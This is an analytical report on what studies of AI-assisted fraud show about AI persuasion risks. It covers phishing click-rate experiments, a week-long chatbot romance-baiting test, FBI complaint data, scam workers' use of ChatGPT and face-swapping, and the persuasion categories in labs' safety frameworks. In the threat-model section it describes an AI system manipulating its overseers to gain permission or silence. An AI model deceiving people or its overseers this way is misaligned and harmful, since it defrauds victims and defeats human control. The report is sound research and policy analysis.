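# What evidence from AI-assisted fraud shows about the risk of AI persuasion and manipulation

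## What do the threat models claim, and how could fraud evidence test them?

In AI-assisted fraud, criminals use artificial intelligence to write messages, copy voices or fake faces to deceive their victims. The main tools are large language models, which write fluent text and can hold a conversation, and generators that imitate a particular person's voice or appearance from recordings. A criminal can use them to write to a stranger in faultless Dutch, answer the reply within seconds, and then call sounding like the stranger's daughter.

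People other than fraudsters may want to use the same tools, on a larger scale or for something other than money. Developers, regulators and researchers have warned that more capable systems could help swing elections or push people into ruinous decisions, and that an AI system might one day manipulate the people who oversee it. Evidence about these larger dangers is thin, and much of it comes from laboratories, whereas fraud leaves victims, bank records and police files. The warnings involve several different claims, and how far the fraud record supports them depends on the claim.

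### Terms

*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. A woman persuades her brother to take the train when she shows him what his car costs each month. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. An estate agent manipulates a couple when he invents a rival bidder to make them sign that afternoon. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) makes the same distinction by contrasting an AI model that gives someone the facts for a sound health decision with one that uses fear to pressure them into a harmful decision.

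*Social engineering* is deceiving a person into an action that harms them or their organisation, such as paying, clicking a link or giving access. For example, a caller might pose as the bank's security team and get a customer to read out the code on her phone. Social engineering is a kind of manipulation, but manipulation can also change only what a person believes. If invented stories turn a voter against a candidate, he may not have acted on that belief yet, and his loss can't be measured.

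*Uplift* is the increase in success, or the saving in time, effort or money, that AI gives over the same attempt without it. If a chatbot cuts the time a job applicant needs to write a cover letter from an evening to twenty minutes, that saving is uplift. If the letters also win her more interviews, that is uplift too. The term always implies a comparison, so an AI-written scam that fools a pensioner is not evidence of uplift if the criminal's old template would have fooled him too.

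A *threat model* is an explicit account of who could harm whom, by what steps and with what result. A family makes a simple one when it decides that burglars would come through the back window in August, while the house is empty, and take the jewellery. This account is specific enough that the family could find it wrong by checking details such as the window.

### Four threat models

Most warnings about AI and persuasion fit one of four threat models.

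| Threat model | Actor | Target | Steps | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fraud | Criminals, alone or in organised groups | Individuals and the staff of firms | Contact the target under a false identity, win trust, ask for money or access, turn the payment into usable cash | Stolen money, stolen access |
| Mass influence | A government, party, company or campaigner | An electorate or another large public | Produce content or conversations in great numbers, reach people, push their opinions in one direction | Distorted elections and public debate |
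| High-stakes misuse | Anyone who can turn a capable model to this end | People facing a serious decision, for example about money or health | Steer each person over the course of a conversation or many conversations | Harmful decisions in large numbers |
| Manipulation by the AI itself | An AI system with ends that its operators did not give it | Its overseers, and outsiders who hold something it needs | Mislead or win over the person, obtain permission, resources or silence | Loss of human control over the system |

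These threat models differ greatly in how many people, and which people, the persuader must convince. A fraudster can ignore everyone who does not answer. If one recipient in a thousand pays, and the average payment is £2,000, then 100,000 messages bring in £200,000. A campaigner who moves one voter in a thousand changes the result only if the election is very close. An AI system that needs a particular engineer's approval must persuade that engineer, or one of the few colleagues with the same authority, though it may get to talk to them every day.

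### OpenAI's persuasion category and its removal

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk that the company would track in its models, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It graded persuasion by the kind of human effort a model could replace at almost no cost. A model at the Low level was as persuasive as a poor-quality article, and one at Medium was as persuasive as an ordinary newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A model at High matched a "country-wide change agent", someone able to alter the outcome of elections. A model at Critical could get "almost anyone to take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest", and OpenAI described such a model as a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

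OpenAI would release a model only if its risk grade after safeguards was Medium or below, and would continue developing it only if that grade was High or below. The company admitted that its thresholds were speculative.

OpenAI places fraud at the Medium level. It wrote that a model at this level would be a significant aid to scammers and to spear phishers, who send deceptive messages tailored to one person using information about them. It compared the effect to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". This comparison is about price, so a model could fit it and still fall far short of the Critical level, which requires messages strong enough to work on people whom no human persuader could move. But The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI will reach superhuman persuasion well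 before superhuman general intelligence.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the document, applies five tests to any capability before the company tracks it:

- someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- evaluations can measure the capability;
- the harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars;
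- the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021;
- the harm is immediate, or no feasible measure can repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many such risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In its announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead rely on its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

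The news article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion can be gravely dangerous for children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies downgrading a risk just as their systems approach it. One safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked for anonymity, found the decision reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a chemical weapon. As an example of persuasion that may do good, Goldman and Kahn cite researchers at Cornell and MIT who found that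 conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the most developed reply in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He could find only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be immediate or beyond repair. He accepted that a company has less need to prepare in advance for a harm that people can deal with after it begins. But he argued that people persuaded by a system will not want to undo the result, so a harm that looks repairable may never be repaired. He added that a model at the Critical level could convince its users that it was not at that level, and that society could not be expected to cope with this.

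OpenAI's stated reason emphasizes the severity of the harm more than its reversibility, so the reply does not fully address it. The reply also describes only what would follow if a model became persuasive enough, without evidence that any model is close. Still, it identifies the central question in the dispute, which is whether people notice manipulation and correct course. Most fraud victims do notice, because their money is gone. Fraud records are made up of people who found out, so they provide little evidence about manipulation that leaves its targets content.

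The removal was also less complete than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had stopped grading how persuasive its models are, but in its 2025 framework it still treated social engineering as a step that an AI system might take by itself. The framework set up "research categories" for risks that OpenAI studied without tracking them fully. One of these, long-range autonomy, covers a model that carries out a long harmful plan without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another covers models that undermine their safeguards, including by deception.

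Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company later wrote to meet its duties under Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before release.

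### Google's threshold and the European code

In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan) announced that Google DeepMind was adding a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A critical capability level is the point at which a model, without countermeasures, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* noted the contrast with OpenAI, which had removed its own category earlier in the year.

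Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, keeps the threshold almost word for word. A model reaches it when its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" during its interactions with people, and extra harm on a severe scale would reasonably result. "Extra" means compared with a world without generative AI, so the definition includes uplift. The threshold itself does not list the contexts. Google calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent. The same revision added lower warning levels for less extreme risks from weapons and from misaligned models, but not for manipulation.

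The two companies reason more alike than their categories suggest. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that crosses the manipulation threshold, because the harm would build up slowly and Google considers "social defenses" viable. OpenAI also expects much of the solution to come from society. The practical difference is in testing. Google runs studies with human participants and, according to King, uses such evaluations on its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro, while OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring.

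The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* came out in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter, which is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models (those usable for many different tasks). The code is voluntary and gives developers a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks, which are harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The requirement to assess manipulation had been in some doubt. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional.

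The code describes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour" or beliefs, a phrase OpenAI partly adopted. It names large populations and high-stakes decision-makers as the targets, and persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as the means. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) welcomed the mention of democratic processes but found the language too abstract to act on. It asked for named threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. The criticism is partly fair. The definition gives targets and means but not who would do the manipulating or in what sequence of steps, so it is less specific than a full threat model.

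Two of the four threat models, an AI system acting for its own ends and ordinary fraud, fall largely outside these manipulation categories. Google treats manipulation as misuse by people. It covers systems that act for their own ends under misalignment, with a separate warning level for models stealthy enough to get around basic oversight. OpenAI puts the same danger under loss of control. Ordinary fraud falls outside because each case is too small. The systemic risks in OpenAI's governance framework include losses above $1 billion from a single incident. If 100,000 people each lost $10,000 to separate scams, the losses would total $1 billion, but each incident would be far below that threshold.

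### Fraud as a test

One reason to look to fraud for evidence about these dangers, even though the developers define them so differently, is that the stakes are real. King cautions that behaviour in Google's controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them. A participant in a simulated investment task knows that a researcher is watching and that her savings are safe, while a fraud victim is deciding about her own money.

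In fraud, criminals also face people and institutions trying to stop them. Criminals keep tools that make money and drop those that don't, whatever the tools' makers or critics believe. Banks and mail filters block some attempts, and wary customers resist others. Fraud evidence therefore shows how much of a model's effect remains after resistance, whereas laboratory results show what it can do to people who have no special reason to resist and no institution protecting them.

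Fraud losses are also easier to measure than changes of opinion, because each payment has a date, an amount and a recipient. Researchers have to infer a change of opinion from surveys, and it may have many causes. Regulators have begun to ask for evidence of this general kind. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office discussed with the code's signatories how information from real-world use could complement testing before release. If developers intend to monitor for manipulation after release, evidence from fraud gives an early indication of what they can detect.

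Loss figures alone cannot show how much AI contributes to fraud. Some victims are too ashamed to report it, and reports seldom establish whether the criminal used AI. Losses can also rise for other reasons, such as more people banking by phone or criminals hiring more staff. Researchers therefore also need experiments to isolate the effect of AI and interviews to learn how criminals work.

A weak effect is also hard to interpret, because persuasion is only one step in a fraud. A gang may convince more victims than it has bank accounts to receive their money. Better messages would then add little to its takings, and the loss figures would understate how persuasive AI is. The step that limits the whole operation is its *bottleneck*. A campaign to shift opinion needs no bank account, so its bottleneck may be a different step.

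Fraud evidence tests some of the four threat models better than others. It tests the criminal fraud model directly. It also tests the claim about price that OpenAI attached to its Medium level. If criminals, who have strong motives to use AI, had found it neither cheaper nor more effective than their old methods, that would seriously weaken the claim that AI provides a vast, cheap workforce. Fraud provides almost no evidence about the Critical level, because scammers who can profit from one reply in a thousand don't need AI that can persuade almost anyone.

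### Three questions for every finding

A finding about one kind of deception or one generation of AI *transfers* if it also holds for another. Whether each finding about fraud transfers depends on the answers to three questions.

Evidence from fraud may not apply to other goals. A fraudster needs one act, usually a payment, and the relationship can collapse afterwards. Someone who wants to change a vote needs the voter's new belief to last until polling day, through conversations with friends and exposure to the other side. Some evidence suggests that results may not transfer even between similar goals. Google's nine studies, with over 10,000 participants, covered areas including finance and health, and King reports that success in one domain did not predict success in another.

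**Does the evidence apply to other targets?** Fraud victims differ from people who deleted the message, and probably differ more from an engineer whose job is to supervise an AI system. Much AI-assisted fraud also depends on impersonating someone the victim trusts, such as her bank or her daughter. The engineer knows that he is talking to an AI system, so impersonation would lose most of its force, and the system would have to rely on false reports, flattery or plausible argument. However, he may have come to trust the system over months of good work, and few fraudsters get the chance to build that kind of trust.

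**Does it hold for stronger systems?** Fraud statistics describe the models criminals were using at the time of the crime, and those models are old by the time the statistics are published. Some findings become outdated faster than others. A finding that AI-written messages deceive people no more often than a skilled human's depends on the ability of a particular model, so a better model can overturn it within months. If a bank holds large transfers for a day and calls the customer on a number it already has, the protection comes from the procedure, and a more persuasive message does not shorten the delay. A stronger system might still persuade the customer to confirm the payment when the bank calls.

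## How much better does AI make deception in controlled tests?

The measured benefit of using AI for deception depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. AI has clearly beaten bulk messages, which criminals send unchanged to thousands of people. The results conflict when researchers compare AI with a person who has put some effort into the target. A human expert did more than twice as well as AI in one experiment, experts and AI tied in another, and AI did more than twice as well as trained novices in a third.

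These experiments measure a *compliance rate*, the share of people who do what they are asked, such as clicking a link or installing an app, but none measures stolen money.

### Personalised emails against bulk emails

In the largest test, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, USENIX Security 2026). A real phishing email is meant to get its reader to click a harmful link or hand over a password. The link in the test emails led to a page of advice.

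Web searches for the employees' email addresses found public information about 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these, a chain of small language models turned the search results into a profile, picked a plausible sender from a list of invented ones and wrote an individual email, typically an invitation to a conference or to collaborate. A researcher wrote individual emails by hand for another 100. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, either a password-reset notice adapted from earlier training or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

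| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic (both versions) | 3,653 | 144 | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the AI-written emails, but they divided the 330 clicks by the 3,310 emails sent, whereas their other rates use emails delivered. Per email delivered, the AI rate is 10.4%. They also report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74, but that figure combines the AI-written emails with the human-written ones, which together drew 354 clicks from 3,276 deliveries (10.8%). The click rate for the AI emails alone was about 2.6 times the rate for the generic ones.

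Even 2.6 is too high, because the two groups weren't comparable. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the search had found nothing, and those employees clicked on only 3.6% of them. To check for this problem, the researchers had also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information. Of the 547 who received one, 32 (5.9%) clicked. AI personalisation therefore raised the click rate among comparable people from 5.9% to 10.4%, or about 1.8 times. Because this comparison includes only 32 clicks on generic emails, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.25 to 2.5.

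A week before the test, the university warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming and told them to delete anything suspicious, which probably lowered every click rate. The researchers also set the spam filter to let all the emails through, so the rates don't account for emails a filter would have stopped. These conditions applied to all the groups and should matter less for the ratio between them. The password-reset notice is a bigger concern for the comparison because it closely resembled emails from earlier training. Some staff may have recognised it, which would make the AI emails look more effective than they were.

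*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment that found a wider gap. The experiment used models from 2024 and randomly divided 101 people into four groups. In the group sent an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% in a group sent emails that an AI system had personalized after searching the web for each recipient.

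With about 25 people in each group, the spam email's 12% is three people. The 95% confidence intervals run from 4% to 30% for the spam email's true rate, and from about 19 to 65 percentage points for the AI's lead over it. Even a 19-point lead would be a large effect. The size of the lead also depends on the spam email chosen. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024 preprint) used one from the researchers' own inboxes, which they toned down until email programs stopped blocking it.

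The 54% comes from participants who expected to receive targeted marketing emails, so it is not a forecast for an ordinary inbox. They had signed up at universities for a $5 gift card or donation and had stated their affiliation and field of work. An email from a stranger about their field would have matched what they expected, and the AI began its search from the facts they had supplied. The staff in Braunschweig had been told to expect a trick. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between 54% and 10%, so we can learn much about AI only from comparisons within each study.

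### How much personal detail helps

In Braunschweig, having more information about a person did not make AI personalisation work better. Czybik and colleagues split the recipients of AI emails into thirds by the length of the profile the AI had compiled. The click rate was 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle third and 6.3% for the longest. Generic emails to people with short, medium and long profiles had click rates between 5.5% and 6.6%. AI personalisation thus more than doubled the click rate among people with short profiles and made almost no difference among those with long ones, although each generic rate is based on only ten or twelve clicks.

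Czybik and colleagues compared the wording of the profiles with that of the emails to find out why. The models tended to repeat the facts when they had only a few, but when they had many, they paraphrased, dropped details and strayed off topic, so the emails had less to do with their recipients. People with a large public presence may also be warier, but they clicked on the generic emails about as often as others. If wariness is the explanation, it must apply mainly to invitations from strangers, which well-known academics often receive.

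A Brigham Young University survey of 180 working adults in the United States found that detail does help phishing emails when it is accurate (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, *Engineered Persuasion*, 2026). Participants supplied facts about their own jobs, which GPT-4o used to write roughly eight phishing emails for each person at four levels of detail. The lowest level mentioned only the workplace, and the highest added the person's name, title and duties, a coworker and a project they shared. Participants knew that the emails were simulated and said what they would do with each one.

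Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of emails at the lowest level of detail and 43.0% at the highest. The two levels in between, at about 36%, did not differ clearly from the lowest, so only the emails that included the coworker and project were clearly more effective. Among people who would not click, the share who said they would report the email fell from 37% to 28% with more detail, and more said they would just delete it. In a real organisation, that could delay a warning to other staff.

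The participants' explanations fit the result from Braunschweig. They found an email convincing when its details matched their working day, but about a third of their comments on personal details were negative, mostly because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant, who never writes lesson plans, was put off by a request to bring some. These participants had given the model correct and current facts, whereas the models in Braunschweig had to work out from web pages which facts belonged to the target and which mattered. A criminal who wants the larger effect therefore needs a few correct, relevant facts, such as who is working with whom this month, which a long public biography may not contain.

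The Utah news site KSL reported that people are 2.3 times more likely to click messages that mention a coworker than messages from a generic organisation. The number appears to be the survey's odds ratio of 2.29 between the highest and lowest levels of detail. Odds are the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click, so they rise faster than the chance itself. The share of emails that people said they would click rose by only about a third.

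### AI against human writers

The survey had no human-written emails, so it shows what improves an AI's message but not whether a person would have written a better one. The Braunschweig test compared the AI with a senior researcher who had expertise in phishing. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing, using the same kind of public information and the same invented senders as the AI. Of the 99 recipients reached, 24 clicked, or about 24%. The margin of error runs from about 17% to 34%, well above the AI's 10.4%.

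The AI was far cheaper than writing emails by hand. It took about 45 seconds per email and cost about $0.03, including the web searches. If the researcher's time cost $30 an hour, each handwritten email would cost $3.50 and each click about $14, compared with about 30 cents per click for the AI. These costs fit OpenAI's comparison of a Medium-level model to a cheap workforce. However, a generic email costs almost nothing to send, and 5.9% of similar people clicked on it. AI personalisation is therefore most useful to a criminal with a limited list of targets, because one with millions of addresses can send more generic emails instead.

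The expert's 24.2% came from one person spending seven minutes per target, so it is hard to see why Czybik and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. An expert with more time, or a stronger model, might do better.

In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on emails written by human experts, the same as for fully automated emails, and 56% clicked on AI emails that a person had checked and adjusted. The researchers concluded in their preprint that AI performed on par with human experts. But each group had only about 25 people, so 54% is 13 or 14 people, and the true rate for either group could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The measured difference between the two is zero, with a margin of error of 28 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a lead as large as the expert's 14 points in Braunschweig. Measuring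 the difference to within 10 points would take about 190 people per group. The researchers had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants in total to detect a large effect, which is enough to show that tailored emails beat spam but too few to show that two kinds of good email are equally effective.

The human experts also had a different task from the AI. According to the preprint by Heiding and colleagues, the experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an offer to join a cross-disciplinary research project, while the AI wrote a new email for each person. The tie therefore means that a good template did as well as individual AI messages in a group of students and academics whom one offer could plausibly suit. Heiding and colleagues accept that such a template would work less well on a large and varied group. They did not test a human who studies each target, the kind of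 writer who beat the AI in Braunschweig.

In an earlier Brigham Young study, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and human writers wrote text messages from the same short descriptions of real volunteers. But the human writers were 99 undergraduates from courses on cybersecurity or deception. The students had 15 minutes to write up to four messages, and the researchers discarded the weakest. Each of 25 volunteers then ranked twelve messages written for them, six by AI and six by students, and marked the point in the ranking above which they would click.

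The volunteers said they would click on 42 of the 150 AI messages (28%) and 32 of the 150 student messages (21.3%). If there were no real difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time, so the result does not establish that the AI was better. The subject of a message made a bigger difference than whether an AI or a student wrote it. Volunteers said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, but only 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about something they had posted on social media. When asked which messages an AI had written, they were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

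KSL reported that AI matched or outperformed humans "in 80% of cases", but the study contains no such count. The figure appears to come from an estimated 80.3% probability that AI messages have any advantage, however small. The same calculation gives only about a 20% probability that the AI's odds of a click are more than 1.5 times the students'.

### A week of conversation

Some frauds depend on weeks of conversation, in which patience and attention may count for more than they do in a single message, where the writer has one chance to pick the right story. In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal sends friendly or romantic messages over a long period and then draws the victim into a fraudulent investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI could carry on the friendly conversation and interviewed people who had worked in such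 scams.

Researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed that both were human. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' manuals, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

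Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. Participants also reported trusting the AI more overall and sent it most of their messages. Several described it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

Gressel and colleagues call the AI's compliance rate significantly higher. Whether it was depends on how many people installed both apps, which can't be worked out from the two percentages. Every participant met both partners, so only people who agreed to one request and refused the other count as evidence of a difference. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people complied with only the AI and nobody complied with only the human. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four, and one at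 least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

Another ten people started the week but withdrew, which Gressel and colleagues attributed to lack of time or interest. If all ten would have refused both requests, the rates would fall to 31% and 13%, but the AI's rate would still be higher by the same proportion. The withdrawals would bias the comparison only if the people who left felt differently about the two partners, for example if some quit because they found the AI tiresome.

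A more serious weakness is that the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, each with a different excuse. A participant might want help organising her work but have no interest in puzzles, whoever suggests them. The researchers could have dealt with this by swapping the apps for half the participants.

The human partners were not scammers either. They came from a university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues note that real scam workers have months of practice and may be working under threat, so they would probably do better. But real scam workers also manage dozens of conversations at once and might give each victim less attention than these partners gave each participant. An AI can easily give every victim constant attention, so that part of its advantage could well carry over to real fraud.

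Two other features of the study limit how far its result applies to fraud and to manipulation more widely. The researchers required participants to keep talking, whereas a scammer loses many targets in the first few messages. The AI also benefited because people assumed they were talking to a human. A few participants had doubts during the week but accepted simple excuses. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, though Gressel and colleagues suspect that hindsight helped. An AI system trying to win over its own overseer would lack this advantage, because the overseer would already know it was an AI.

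### Why the studies disagree about skilled humans

The studies that compared AI with people used different models, different human rivals and different outcomes.

| Study | AI | Human rival | Outcome | AI rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Small, locally run models | One phishing expert, seven minutes per target | Click at work | 10.4% | 24.2% |
| Heiding and colleagues | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Experts, one email for the whole group | Click by a recruited volunteer | 54% | 54% |
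| Francia and colleagues | GPT-4 | Students, 15 minutes for up to four messages | Stated click | 28% | 21.3% |
| Gressel and colleagues | Mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet | University recruits with six hours' training | App installed after a week of chat | 46% | 18% |

AI may have done better in some studies than in others because the models were stronger, the human opponents were weaker, or both. The human won clearly only against the small models, which Czybik and colleagues chose for privacy and because a criminal might want to avoid a company's servers. In a small trial they ran, ChatGPT compiled better profiles than those models did. But the human opponents also get weaker down the table, from an expert working on each target to novices with six hours' training. None of the four studies compared a leading model with an expert who wrote to each target separately, and none used a model released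 after early 2025.

Comparing studies from different years has the same problem. Heiding and colleagues present the tie between AI and human experts as progress, because AI had needed human help to match experts in studies from the year before. Czybik and colleagues describe one of those earlier experiments, which Heiding also worked on. GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44% in that experiment, and human emails up to 79%. In the later experiment, both reached 54%. Most of the gap closed because the human rate fell by 25 points, while the AI rate rose by only 10. Human experts are unlikely to have become much less skilled in a year, so differences in the emails and participants are a more likely reason.

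The tests also measured different outcomes. Someone asked whether they would click faces no consequences and isn't distracted, while someone at work may click between two meetings with little thought. Success in the week-long chat depends more on persistence than on a clever opening. The four results would therefore be consistent if AI were worse than an expert at choosing a pretext but better than most people at keeping up a conversation.

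### Why a click is not a loss

Most phishing attacks need more than a click to succeed. The victim may have to type a password on a fake page, the criminal has to get past any further login check, and someone has to turn the access into money. In the Braunschweig test, people who clicked saw a page of advice, and in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues they saw a survey. Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, but that figure comes from an economic model, not from data on criminals' actual profits.

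A higher click rate does not necessarily mean proportionately more losses, because some clicks are less likely to lead to a loss than others. Someone who clicks on a password-reset notice expects to enter a password, while someone who clicks on a conference invitation may only want to see the programme. In Braunschweig, the human-written generic email was a password reset and most of the AI's emails were invitations, so the AI's emails could get more clicks and still collect fewer passwords. The extra people who click on a better message may also be more hesitant and stop at the next step.

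The value of extra clicks also depends on how many the criminal needs. Czybik and colleagues note that a single compromised employee is often enough to get into an organisation's systems. Suppose a criminal emails 100 staff, who each decide independently whether to click, at the Braunschweig rates for people with public information. A generic email would have a more than 99% chance of getting at least one click, so AI could add almost nothing. With only ten targets, the chance would be about 46% with a generic email, 67% with AI emails and 94% with emails from the expert. AI would therefore help most against small groups, though less than the expert would.

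Installing an app after a week of friendly conversation is even further from losing money. It took participants a minute and some storage space, while victims of romance baiting send their savings, often repeatedly. Gressel and colleagues say that their compliance rates do not predict financial loss. Ten people trusted the AI enough to try a free app, but the experiment does not show how many of them would have sent it money.

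## What has AI changed in real fraud so far?

Some large fraud operations now use AI daily, but nobody has measured how much of the stolen money it accounts for. The main evidence comes from crime reports, interviews with scam workers and posts on criminal forums. All three are much better evidence of where criminals use AI than of what difference it makes.

### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where people in the United States report online crime, began counting AI-related complaints in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They accounted for 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the centre received that year and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

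| Type of crime | All losses | AI-related losses | AI share of losses | AI share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929m | $19m | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% | 0.8% |
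| Phishing | $216m | $10m | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% | 2.2% |

The shares for particular crimes are rougher than the total, because the breakdown by type covers only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints. Investment fraud still clearly accounts for most of the AI-related losses, at 71%. Victims reported losing only about $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble.

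Some of the smaller figures depend on a handful of cases. In business email compromise, a criminal usually poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. Only 135 of these complaints mentioned AI, and their losses totaled $30 million. A single fraud can cost almost that much. Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?* cites a case that Hong Kong police described in 2024, in which a fake video of a company's finance chief led an employee to send criminals $25 million.

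### Why the count could be too low or too high

The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it refers to AI. According to Shadow AI Watch, the bureau told The Register that it identifies these complaints from victims' statements and keywords, and that the true number could be higher.

Victims can easily miss a scammer's use of AI. If a scammer has ChatGPT correct his English, the victim sees only good English. Phishing messages are mostly text, and only 0.4% of phishing complaints mention AI. A victim is more likely to suspect AI in a video of a celebrity recommending an investment, especially after learning that the celebrity had nothing to do with it.

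AI-related investment losses were $632 million, out of more than $8 billion in all investment losses. The FBI argues that this gap shows many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, but the same gap would exist if most of the scammers had not used AI.

The count could also be too high. Victims may assume that a scammer who was charming and always available was an AI, even if he was human. The FBI's definition also seems to include complaints that mention AI for other reasons. For example, a victim might report that a fake trading platform promised profits from an "AI trading robot", even if people wrote every message, or might mention asking a chatbot whether the platform was genuine. The FBI's breakdown does not separate these cases, which could be common in investment fraud, the category with the largest AI share.

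A larger estimate of online crime losses from the Consumer Federation of America appears to add no new information about AI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the federation put the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including unreported losses, and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's. The federation appears to have multiplied the FBI's figures by the same factor, which leaves the AI share at 4.3%.

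### What scam workers say about AI

People who have worked in scam operations know about uses of AI that victims cannot see. Besides their experiment with week-long chats, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level workers, many of them victims of human trafficking, and the others included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of their daily operations.

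Workers copied text into ChatGPT and pasted its answers into their chats with victims. Thirty of the 34 described using a VPN, which hides a user's location, to reach the service. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

Workers used ChatGPT mainly for three tasks:

- polishing a rough draft, for example to make it sound like an upper-class professional;
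- translating messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian;
- drafting a reply from the victim's latest messages or the whole chat.

Face-swapping software was also routine. Workers used it for short video calls in which the victim wanted to see that the person was real.

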